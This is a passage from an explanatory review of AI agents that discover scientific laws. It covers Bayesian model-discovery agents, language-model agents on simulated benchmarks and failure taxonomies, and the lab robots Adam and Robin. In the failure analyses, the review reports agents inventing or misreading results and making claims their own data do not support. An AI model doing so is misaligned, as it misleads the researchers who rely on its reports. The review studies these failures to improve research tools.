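where μₘ(x) is the rate that law m predicts and μ̄(x) is the weighted average prediction. In the X and Y example, V is 0.02 for forcing X at the start, 0 for forcing it after "X causes Y" is ruled out, and 0.0225 for then forcing Y, the same order as the information gains. The two measures can diverge. V has no upper limit, whereas an experiment can't yield more information than the investigator lacks. In the enzyme tests V also ignores the fact that noise grows with the rate.

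In one example run, the true law combined Michaelis–Menten kinetics with an inhibitor and a temperature effect. After six measurements the fit was inadequate, and new proposals enlarged the pool of candidate laws from nine to fourteen. After eight measurements, the agent's confidence was high enough for it to cut the pool to six. After fifteen, the fit was again inadequate, and one of three new laws sharply reduced the error.

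The predictive check would not have helped the investigator who left out "X causes Y", because a model with a hidden common cause correctly predicts every trial in which somebody forces Y. The agent looks for experiments on which its current models disagree, so it may never test a wrong prediction that they all share.

### Enzymes, patients and neurons

Murphy tested the agent on three kinds of simulated system, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the language model. For the enzymes, the agent had 25 measurements, three initial ones and 22 that it chose. A run passed if the error in log(1 + rate) on new conditions was below 0.05. The agent passed 78.4 per cent of 171 runs (three for each of the 57 laws), while LLM-AutoSciLab passed 15.8 per cent.

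That gap applies to small measurement budgets. Kabra and colleagues report that, with more measurements, their system reached a stricter error threshold of 0.01 on 50.9 per cent of tasks. Murphy also switched off its intermediate rounds of equation fitting. At ten measurements, Murphy found and fixed a fault in how it selected among laws, which cut its error about ninefold.

The agent could pass without finding the right law. In one task, it found the true formula but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, for the second substrate, the product and the acidity, and still passed with an error of 0.033. In another, the true rate was a simple power of the substrate concentration, so it rose without limit as the concentration increased. The agent chose a law that levels off and failed with an error of 0.115. LLM-AutoSciLab passed that task with an error of 0.018. Its law was a product of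 powers of all seven inputs, and most of the irrelevant inputs had exponents close to zero.

The glucose test uses 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Each patient is a system of equations with 13 hidden variables, and the agent sees only noisy readings of glucose and insulin over six hours. It starts with two recorded episodes and chooses four more from a menu of 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. It then forecasts the same patient's response to twelve new combinations, given readings from the first 45 minutes of each. Murphy compared the agent with a language model that forecasts directly from the data and with two conventional methods: a linear forecast from recent readings and a search for sparse polynomial equations. The agent predicted glucose much better than all of them, but only tied with the conventional methods on insulin, which is easier to predict.

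For one patient, the agent's leading model after the third episode had two new hidden variables, named for a delay in how insulin spreads and a lag in the glucose sensor. Murphy warns that these names do not establish what the variables correspond to in the body. In another of Murphy's examples, a single model for one patient held 99.81 per cent of the weight after six episodes. That model could not have been the full mechanism, because no model in the pool could have more than six hidden variables. The percentage is the model's weight relative to the others in the pool, not the probability that it is true.

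The third test concerns the electrical behaviour of single neurons. Each of six simulated cells has the standard sodium, potassium and leak currents plus one other mechanism, which is non-standard in five of them. The agent starts with two recordings and chooses eight more from 90 patterns of injected current. Each recording gives only 20 noisy voltage readings. The agent must then predict summary features, such as the number of spikes, for 24 patterns it has not tried.

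Here the treatment of noise mattered more than anything else Murphy varied. The channels that let current through a cell's membrane open and close at random, and models that included this randomness had between a fifth and a third of the error of models that left it out. Both kinds did better than a language model forecasting directly. In a separate demonstration with two candidates, a plain cell and one with an extra current, the method that left out random channel behaviour selected the wrong one with high confidence when the cell had about a thousand channels or fewer. The true mechanism was one of the two candidates, so the error came from the assumption about noise, which Bayes' rule cannot correct by itself.

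Murphy also reports weaker results for Claude Opus 4.7 on BoxingGym, an older collection of small simulated problems. In one problem, the agent has to predict which of six students will answer which of six questions correctly. Its forecasts got worse with more data and ended up less accurate than predicting the overall success rate every time. In another, it has to locate hidden sources of a signal. It identified the number of sources, but the experiments it chose led to no better predictions than randomly chosen experiments did.

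### What each part contributes

The enzyme tests include versions of the agent with one component removed. The version without a language model had only the nine textbook laws in its library, and its pass rate at 15 measurements was 33 percentage points lower than the full agent's. Both versions passed every run on those nine laws, so the whole loss came from the 48 laws outside the library, where the pass rate fell by 40 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the language model's initial suggestions from that of the later ones, which the predictive check triggers.

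In a subset of twelve enzyme tasks, choosing experiments by disagreement reduced the squared error to about a third of what random experiments gave. The error fell to about an eighth when Murphy estimated the marginal likelihood by simulation instead of using BIC. The cruder BIC version still made better predictions overall, although the two versions also differed in other ways. Kabra and colleagues also found that their system did substantially worse without experiments aimed at disagreement.

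Many agents choose their experiments by verbal reasoning instead. The language model is given the results so far and proposes what to try next. One of Murphy's baselines does this and then forecasts new results without writing down an equation. Another forecasts in the same way but receives the experiments that the Model Discovery Agent chose. Both did much worse than the agent on the enzymes. The second baseline had the same data as the agent, so the agent's advantage over it must come from how the agent uses the data. Murphy cautions that the agent also uses computation for numerical fitting, which these baselines do not.

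The language model made slightly better forecasts from experiments it had picked itself than from those the agent had picked. Murphy's explanation is that experiments that distinguish between equations are not necessarily the most useful examples for a forecaster that has no equations.

A closer comparison is with a version of Box's Apprentice, a system that keeps one model at a time, written as a program, and has a language model choose the experiment that would most improve it. On five BoxingGym problems, the Model Discovery Agent did as well or better, with an advantage ranging from none to several orders of magnitude. But the two systems differ both in how they choose experiments and in how many models they keep, so the result does not show which difference mattered. None of these comparisons fits the agent's pool of models to experiments chosen by a language model, which would directly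 test whether calculating the models' disagreement is a better way to choose. The evidence so far shows only that calculating disagreement often works better than choosing at random.

### Why Murphy scores predictions

Kabra and colleagues count a law as recovered only if it has the right form. Murphy scores forecasts instead, because different mechanisms can make similar predictions. A second reason is that a neuron can be described at several levels of detail. Some models follow the randomness more closely than the standard equations do, and others reduce the cell to two variables or fewer. Murphy thinks none of these is the single true model, and that scientists look for the coarsest one that is adequate for what they want to predict or understand.

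The agent's weights would also be a poor measure of whether it had found the truth. The language model proposes the allowed range for each constant after seeing the data, and a narrow range around a good fit can inflate a model's marginal likelihood. Murphy therefore does not claim that the weights are calibrated probabilities.

A good forecast is weak evidence for the mechanism behind it. On NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws that Kabra and colleagues also used, an equation-fitting program called PySR matched the numbers closely on 75 per cent of tasks but found the right form of equation on only 24 per cent. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) predicted each enzyme's rate from 20 random experiments without using rate laws. Instead, it used language models to design a kernel, a rule for how similar two experimental conditions are. On five mechanisms unlike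 those used to develop it, the kernel designed with GPT-6 Astra cut the error by almost half compared with a well-tuned standard kernel. It predicts rates by combining familiar curve shapes with local variations, and does not propose a reaction mechanism.

Murphy's design also has a mismatch, because the agent picks experiments to find out which model is right but is scored on its forecasts. If two models give the same forecast for every condition in the test, an experiment that distinguishes them cannot improve the score. Murphy describes an alternative that would value each experiment by how much it improves the forecasts, but leaves it for future work. That alternative would skip experiments that distinguish such models, even though they could help an investigator learn how the system works.

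## How well do language-model agents recover a planted mechanism, and why do they fail?

Murphy scored agents only on their forecasts. When researchers plant the mechanism, they can also score an agent's account of it, and agents often do well on one score and badly on the other.

### Programs, languages and equations

Geng and colleagues planted three kinds of mechanism in their black boxes. Some boxes held a short program that transforms a list of whole numbers, for example by keeping only the third. Others held a formal language, which is a rule for which strings of letters the box accepts. The rest held an equation from economics for the value of a basket of goods,

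U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

where xᵢ is the quantity of good i, the weights aᵢ add up to one, and r governs how readily one good can replace another. The agent never saw U. It learned only which of two baskets was worth more.

In the passive condition, the agent received between 2 and 100 random examples. In the active condition, it started with ten and could then choose its own queries for up to 50 rounds. The main agent was GPT-4o, and a slightly older version of GPT-4o scored the written accounts of programs and languages out of ten. For comparison, Geng and colleagues ran a Bayesian program for each kind of problem, built on the assumption that the true rule was among its hypotheses.

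With very few random examples, GPT-4o beat the Bayesian programs on lists and languages, perhaps because it had already learned which rules are common. It stopped improving after about ten examples, while the Bayesian programs kept getting better.

The extra examples can provide evidence against a rule that is too broad, even when they all fit it. One of the languages consists of n A's followed by n B's and 2n C's, so the box accepts AABBCCCC but not ABBCC. The passive examples are all strings that the box accepts, and they all fit the broader rule "some A's, then some B's, then some C's". But under that rule, it would be a coincidence that the numbers of A's and B's always match. If each number were equally likely to be anything from one to four, the chance of a match in all of ten strings would be about one in a million. By Bayes' rule, each further example is more evidence against the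 broader rule.

When GPT-4o could choose its queries, it first supposed that the numbers of A's and B's could vary. It worked out the correct rule after finding that the box rejects ABCCCC and accepts AABBCCCC. It then tried a string with a different n, ABCC, which the box accepted.

GPT-4o scored higher on all three kinds of box when it chose its own queries. To test whether this was because the chosen queries were more informative than random examples, Geng and colleagues used a "yoked" design from research on human learning, giving GPT-4o the queries and results from the active condition as passive data. It did worse with this data than when it chose the queries itself. The Bayesian programs didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries. Llama 3.3, another language model, did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, and did best with its own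 queries.

Geng and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from testing its own beliefs, which makes sense because an experiment that separates one agent's candidate rules may not separate another's. But the yoked GPT-4o also lacked the written analysis that accompanied the original queries. Stopping every five queries to analyse its data raised GPT-4o's score from 24.1 to 34.7 on languages and from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs. The yoked comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the queries.

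Human experts also examined 20 bad failures on each kind of box, all from the passive condition, and found two main patterns. In overcomplication, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly elaborate rule. In overlooking, it neglects some of the data or settles for a vague rule. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on equations, while the failures on languages were more evenly split. Choosing queries helped most on the simpler programs and the harder equations.

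All the language models in this study date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. The finding about other agents' experiments might still hold, and a later test with newer models provides some evidence on whether it does.

### An episode in CausaLab

That test is CausaLab, the simulated crystal laboratory that Yang and colleagues built. Suppose a crystal has a radiation level R, a temperature T and a conductivity C, all of which the agent can shift, and a frequency F, which it can't. The hidden structural causal model might be

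T := base value + 2R

C := base value + R

F := 20 + 2T + C

These numbers are invented, but real episodes have the same form. The agent first sees two records of earlier crystals. It can then make 12 shift interventions on an experimental crystal when there are four variables. A shift intervention changes only a property's base value. At every step, the agent must write down its data, its hypothesized arrows, an equation for frequency and its next experiment.

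| Step | R | T | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Raise the base value of R by 1 | 6 | 22 | 31 | 95 |
| Then raise the base value of T by 1 | 6 | 23 | 31 | 97 |
| Then raise the base value of C by 1 | 6 | 23 | 32 | 98 |

Raising R by 1 added 2 to the temperature, 1 to the conductivity and 5 to the frequency. The later steps show that each unit of temperature adds 2 to the frequency and each unit of conductivity adds 1. R's effect through temperature and conductivity is therefore 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This accounts for the whole change in frequency, so R has no direct arrow to frequency.

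Finally, the agent must work out the frequency of a second crystal, which follows the same model but has different properties. If its temperature is 50 and its conductivity is 40, the answer is 20 + 100 + 40 = 160. This calculation uses only the equation for F, so an agent that didn't know radiation affects temperature would also get it right.

For this reason Yang and colleagues score the arrows separately. Precision is the share of the agent's arrows that really exist, and recall is the share of the real arrows that the agent found. F1 combines the two:

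F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 1 only if the agent finds every arrow and invents none. In the example, an agent that reported only the two arrows into F would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. It would still predict every frequency correctly.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to high, on graphs with six variables. Precision, recall and F1 are averages over the graphs.

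| Evidence | Correct frequency | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 records, 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With records alone, GPT-5.2 found every arrow into frequency and reported no false ones, but it missed almost all the others. The design of the test explains part of this. Frequency has the same base value in every crystal, so its equation can be worked out by simple algebra from enough records. The other properties have base values that vary between crystals, so the records show the links among them only as correlations. An agent that sensibly declined to guess the direction of those links would also score about 0.47, so the low score reflects the limits of passive observation at least as much as bad reasoning.

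Adding interventions to the records let GPT-5.2 recover most of the graph. Its accuracy on frequency was 12 points lower than with records alone, but Yang and colleagues ran each setting once on at most 50 graphs, so the difference is six graphs or fewer.

The result for interventions alone is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents need some records to narrow the possibilities before they can use interventions well. But in a smaller version with four variables, GPT-5.2 made three interventions, saw no earlier records, and predicted the frequency correctly on every graph, even though its F1 for the arrows into frequency was only 0.32. It probably needed the correct equation to get every frequency right, so some of the low scores may come from agents that worked out the equation but didn't write it in the required form.

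A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, had the opposite problem. It often found the arrows but missed the numbers in the equation, so with two records and 12 interventions on four-variable graphs, it had an F1 of 0.79 but got only 48 per cent of the frequencies right. When Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones, that share halved to 24 per cent, while F1 fell only to 0.74.

GPT-5-mini was also given a ready-made series of interventions, selected to leave few possible graphs, instead of choosing its own. On four-variable graphs, its prediction accuracy rose from 48 to 90 per cent, but the F1 score for its proposed graph fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Accuracy also rose and F1 fell on six-variable graphs. These results only partly agree with the yoked experiment, because the supplied interventions greatly improved the agent's predictions but not its proposed graphs, even though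 they had been selected to reveal the correct graph.

Many agents also stopped too soon. GPT-5-mini left about half its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs. The failed runs tended to end with an equation that contradicted the agent's own data. In the example, F = 40 + T + C gives the right frequency for the first row of the table but 93 instead of 95 for the second. Yang and colleagues added a step, requiring no new experiments, in which the agent had to check its hypothesis against its data before answering. Accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48 to 60 per cent.

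### Worlds with altered physics

CausaLab avoids the problem of memorised answers by drawing a new mechanism for each episode. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) instead alters familiar laws, in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. In a task about gravity, for example, the agent sets two masses and the distance between them, and the simulator returns a force that doesn't follow Newton's formula. The easiest tasks present the altered law by itself, and the harder ones embed it in a system with other equations.

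*NewtonBench* scores an agent by the percentage of laws it recovers in the right form, even if the constants are wrong. In the original tests, GPT-5 scored highest, with 75.9 per cent overall but only 40.3 per cent on complex systems, according to a summary of the paper. Giving the stronger models tools for running code lowered their scores.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for language models using ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered 37.7 per cent of the laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6 per cent and Muse-Glimmer-30B 66.5 per cent. For the hardest laws in complex systems, the scores ranged from 4 to 13 per cent. These are small or inexpensive models, so their scores do not show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

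*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes larger changes to physics. Its 22 simulated worlds include invisible particles, an extra dimension, and a force that alternates between attraction and repulsion. In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent places particles and chooses when to measure them. After the last round, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The agent passes if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10 per cent of the variance in their motion and an LLM judge gives the explanation at least nine points out of ten.

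| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Passed at least once in five | Explanation score (0 to 1) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |

GPT-5.5 made better predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed more worlds. GPT-5.5's pass rate stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settles on a law early and then adjusts the constants. They also ran a version in which the particles started at random positions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose the positions themselves, but choosing made little difference for open-source models.

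The judge was an earlier Claude model, which might favour other Claude models. The judge rated GPT-5.5 higher when both models had eight rounds or fewer, so any bias was probably not large.

Explanations are also difficult to score because the same law can be described in different ways. In one world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force, and its program predicted the positions of new particles almost perfectly. The judge gave the explanation five points out of ten because it missed the "fractional" operator in the designers' equations. Some fractional operators produce exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions. If this was one of them, Qwen3.5 lost points even though its law was correct.

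A formula that fits the data well can still be wrong. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds? (2026)*, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research, describes a nuclear-physics task in which a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force, which differed only in their random seed, show how much depends on the choice of experiment. In one, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated. It measured them over a longer period, concluded that the force changes with time, and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the other, it guessed from the first moments of motion that the force was steady and proportional to 1/r, then measured at shorter and shorter times. The force barely changes during a small part of its cycle, so these measurements could not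 have refuted the steady law. The agent submitted that law after five of its 16 rounds.

All these agents knew they were looking for an unfamiliar law. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested whether agents would notice such a law without a hint. They put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. The agents could push and throw things and build their own instruments. Fourteen rooms each had one altered law, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. A discovery counted only if the agent stated the law correctly and its recorded experiments supported everything it claimed.

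GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also stated the correct law in 16.7 per cent of runs, but the judge ruled that none of its reports had enough evidence. The judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison needs a second judge.

One of GPT-6 Astra's experiments was a good example of how to separate two hypotheses. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. If they swapped, both would stay red, and if they flipped, both would turn blue. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

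GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate rose to 28.6 per cent when Yang, Wang and colleagues told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not improve the rate, because the model stopped after about 40 turns either way. As in CausaLab, the agent's decision to stop mattered more than the limit on its experiments.

### Where the loop breaks

Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of a plain ReAct agent into four types. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and worked on NewtonBench and on the enzyme tasks that Kabra and colleagues designed.

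The first type is the unsupported claim, in which the agent misreads or invents its results. In a milder example from the free-exploration test, DeepSeek-Flash had real results but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. It pushed a ball equally hard on two floor tiles, saw it travel further on the grey one, and concluded that the grey tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

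Another type of failure is narrow search, in which the agent considers too few hypotheses or neglects promising ones. The run that measured an alternating force at ever shorter times is an example. In a failure to revise, the agent recognises that a result conflicts with its hypothesis but keeps the hypothesis. Finally, the agent may have a sound idea but implement it badly, for instance by copying a formula wrongly or submitting a program that crashes.

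Unsupported claims were the most common type of failure on NewtonBench, and narrow search was the most common on the enzyme benchmark. Failure to revise accounted for about a quarter of the failures on each. Plain agents had few chances to revise, because on both benchmarks they proposed a hypothesis in at most 1.2 rounds on average. Most of them evidently submitted the first law they wrote down.

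Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for similar failures in the reasoning agents write as they work. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. Some tasks were routine, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to find something hidden, such as the ions in a solution or the layout of a network of resistors.

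For a sample of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and marked how the steps were connected. The researchers could then search for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no linked test. People also labelled 25 of the runs and agreed with the model 95.7 per cent of the time.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
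| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These figures are easy to overstate. The 68 per cent in the first row is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct will meet no contrary evidence, so it has nothing to revise. The agents neglected results most often in routine tasks (82 per cent of runs), where doing so probably matters least. In tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, they still neglected results in 60 per cent of runs, and 63 per cent of runs contained an untested claim. The labels cover only what the agents wrote, and a model may change its mind without writing that down.

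Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers cannot repair the failures by improving the scaffold, the software that connects the language model to its tools, and will have to train models to reason differently. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5 per cent.

However, they compared only two scaffolds, ReAct and a similar loop with a more structured way of calling tools. Neither makes the agent keep a record of its hypotheses or check them before it answers. A small difference between two similar loops doesn't show that a very different one would fail. They also tried one stronger intervention, giving an agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On the tasks that required hypothesis testing, this helped only when the supplied steps were almost a complete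 solution. That is better evidence for their view, although reading another run's reasoning differs from having to examine one's own.

### Belief tracking and attempts at refutation

Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass, a scaffold that differs much more from ReAct. It keeps a tree of hypotheses, each written so that a computer can calculate its predictions. After every experiment, it compares each hypothesis with all the data and marks each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it, or neither. The language model then judges how probable each hypothesis is, taking into account the hypothesis's errors and complexity. Murphy's agent instead calculates such weights with a formula.

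EpiCompass also gives the agent a list of gaps in the investigation, such as results that no hypothesis explains, inputs that the agent has never varied, and pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has separated. Whenever the agent chooses to propose a new hypothesis, the system generates four candidates, and the language model picks the one that best combines support from the data with a new direction. When the agent first tries to submit an answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree. The agent can then revise its answer, run more experiments or confirm.

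Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with Popper, a method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. In the version tested here, Popper takes the agent's current hypothesis, designs and runs experiments that could prove it wrong, and reports to the agent whether the hypothesis passed. All methods had the same limit on experiments. The table gives the percentage of laws recovered on NewtonBench and the percentage of enzyme laws that predicted new rates accurately.

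| Task and model | ReAct | Popper | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| NewtonBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| NewtonBench, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzymes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Enzymes, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

Popper helped in three of the six comparisons, made no difference in one, and hurt in two, including a 17-point loss for Gemini 3.7 Flash on enzymes. One possible reason is that temperature and acidity shifted the measured enzyme rates by about 5 per cent, and the law the agent had to find left these shifts out. A strict test could therefore reject the correct law, so the value of attempting refutation depends on what counts as a failed prediction. EpiCompass allowed for the shifts by accepting errors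 of up to 6 per cent as support.

EpiCompass did better than ReAct in all six comparisons. This counts against the claim that scaffolds hardly matter, at least for these three models. Yu and colleagues then removed parts of EpiCompass one after another, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to find out which ones helped.

| Version | NewtonBench | Enzymes | Prediction error, DiscoverPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
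| Full system | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also without the final check | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
| Also without choosing among four candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

Belief updates added 11 points on enzymes but only three on NewtonBench, and they did not improve predictions in DiscoverPhysics. The final check helped modestly on enzymes and NewtonBench and cut the DiscoverPhysics error by about two-thirds, consistent with the benefit of verification in CausaLab. Choosing among several candidates made the largest difference on both physics benchmarks. Each row removes one more part from the system, so a different order might give different figures.

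The extra candidates and updates also make EpiCompass call the language model more often than ReAct does, so it might have benefited from more computation. A comparison with Hypothesis Search, which also generates four candidates but keeps no record of beliefs, makes this less likely. On NewtonBench with the same model, Hypothesis Search used about twice as much text per task as EpiCompass and recovered 49.9 per cent of the laws. Yu and colleagues describe their usage measurements as preliminary.

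EpiCompass reduced failures to revise and unsupported claims more than it reduced narrow search. In 243 NewtonBench runs, the share with a failure to revise fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent, and the share with unsupported claims from 25.1 to 19.8 per cent. The share with narrow search fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent, even though the system lists unexplored directions. A scaffold can automatically compare a hypothesis with the data, but the language model still has to propose the right hypothesis and recognise it as the right one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports that agents do not consistently choose the best law among those they have already proposed.

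The improvements in prediction did not always bring better explanations. On the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a tenth of the prediction error with EpiCompass that it had with ReAct, and the share of worlds it passed at least once in three attempts doubled to 36.4 per cent. But its average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. The other two models' explanation scores rose, but much less than their predictions improved.

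## What have automated scientists found in real laboratories?

Researchers can look up the right answer in a simulated world, but in a laboratory they have to check an automated scientist's hypothesis with more experiments, preferably of a different kind. The longest record of such checks comes from the robots that the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built to study baker's yeast. The early robots did not use language models.

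### Adam and the genes of yeast

Yeast makes amino acids and other chemicals in a series of steps. Each step needs an enzyme, which the cell builds from instructions in one or more genes. If a biologist deletes one of these genes, the series can stop at the step that needs the enzyme. The strain then fails to grow on a plain medium, but it recovers if the biologist adds a chemical from further along the series.

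King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, used this effect to test their first system. They wrote the steps that produce three amino acids as a logic program, and the system had to rediscover which gene encoded which enzyme. Some of these steps make a chemical called anthranilate and turn it into tryptophan, one of the three amino acids.

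| Missing enzyme | Nothing added | Anthranilate added | Tryptophan added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that makes anthranilate | no growth | growth | growth |
| Any of the next three | no growth | no growth | growth |

Adding anthranilate distinguishes the first enzyme from the three after it. The robot could not distinguish those three from each other because it had none of the chemicals that lie between them. It had only nine of the 22 chemicals in the pathway. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, more than one enzyme remained possible for five of the eight genes tested. More trials with the same nine chemicals would not have narrowed the possibilities.

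The chemicals also differed greatly in price. On the team's relative scale, anthranilate cost 10 and phosphoenolpyruvate 9,375. Testing every gene with each chemical alone and each pair of chemicals required 360 experiments, or more than 180 days of work for the robot. According to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the program gave each hypothesis a probability and ran the experiment that minimised the expected cost of the investigation. Expected information gain, by contrast, does not account for price. The program therefore ran an expensive experiment only when it expected to save at least as much on later ones. This strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and King and colleagues judged it competitive with human performance.

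In the Robohub interview *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, King later said that this system did no novel science and that its cycle was not yet fully automatic. Its successor, Adam, was meant to do novel science and run the whole cycle automatically. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) used Adam to study "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe yeast must have because the reactions they catalyze seem to occur, but whose genes nobody has identified. Adam's logical model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals.

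Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, explain how Adam reasoned. It looked up genes that encode the orphan enzyme in other organisms, then searched yeast for genes with a similar sequence. Each match became a hypothesis of the form

encodesORFtoEC('YER152C', '2.6.1.39')

where the first term names a yeast gene and the second is the standard code for a type of reaction. From this, the model deduced which added chemicals should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene.

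The robot then grew normal yeast and the deletion strain, each with and without the chemical. It needed all four cultures because a nutrient may help any yeast and a deletion may slow growth for many reasons. In its simplest form, the quantity of interest is

(deletion strain with chemical − without) − (normal strain with chemical − without)

which is zero if the chemical affects both strains equally. Adam compared whole growth curves, using machine learning to see how well they distinguished the strains. It chose and ran these experiments itself, while a technician refilled supplies and removed waste. People had helped to build the model, though, and the University of Cambridge credits two of its biologists with designing the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

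Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. In 18 of the tests, a difference as strong as the one observed would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Five of those 18 hypotheses already had strong published support that was missing from Adam's database, and one was probably wrong. The other twelve are the new findings Adam is known for. A sixth hypothesis with published support failed Adam's test, so the method can also miss a true hypothesis.

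The team checked three of the genes by hand. They purified the protein that each one encodes and found that it carried out a particular reaction in the making of lysine, another amino acid. One of the three already had published support, so these direct assays confirmed two of the twelve new findings. The other ten rested on growth curves, which show only that deleting a gene changes how yeast responds to a chemical. Growth curves make a good case for the mechanism when combined with evidence that the protein performs the reaction.

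One of Adam's conclusions with the strongest statistical support is probably wrong. After tests with eleven chemicals, Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The probability of getting such a result by chance was below one in 10,000. But the gene's protein helps to regulate metabolism, so removing the gene could change growth by disrupting that regulation. Sparkes and colleagues explain that Adam's model did not represent this kind of regulation, so Adam could not consider the alternative. They add that the gene may have both functions.

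Ada Lovelace made an older objection to such machines, that a computer can only do what people know how to order it to do. Adam's findings were arguably implicit in the model and databases that people gave it. *The Automation of Science* accepts that the knowledge was modest but not that it was trivial, since the lysine result sheds light on a 50-year-old puzzle. That seems right, because a database can make a gene a plausible candidate, but testing it still required experiments on yeast.

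King's group has since added language models and automated reasoning to a later robot, Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed loop in which the system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments and uses the results to revise its conclusions, while people set the research priorities.

### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

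Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers far more of biology than Adam did, but it has no robot. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) prompted the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Language-model agents read 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test, and an LLM judge ranked the proposals. The top-ranked proposal concerned the cells behind the retina that engulf and digest worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase this engulfing.

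After reading about 400 more papers, Robin listed 30 existing drugs, and the judge ranked those too. People tested the top five on human cells in dishes and gave Robin the data. One drug, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased engulfing. The best of the ten drugs in a second round was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

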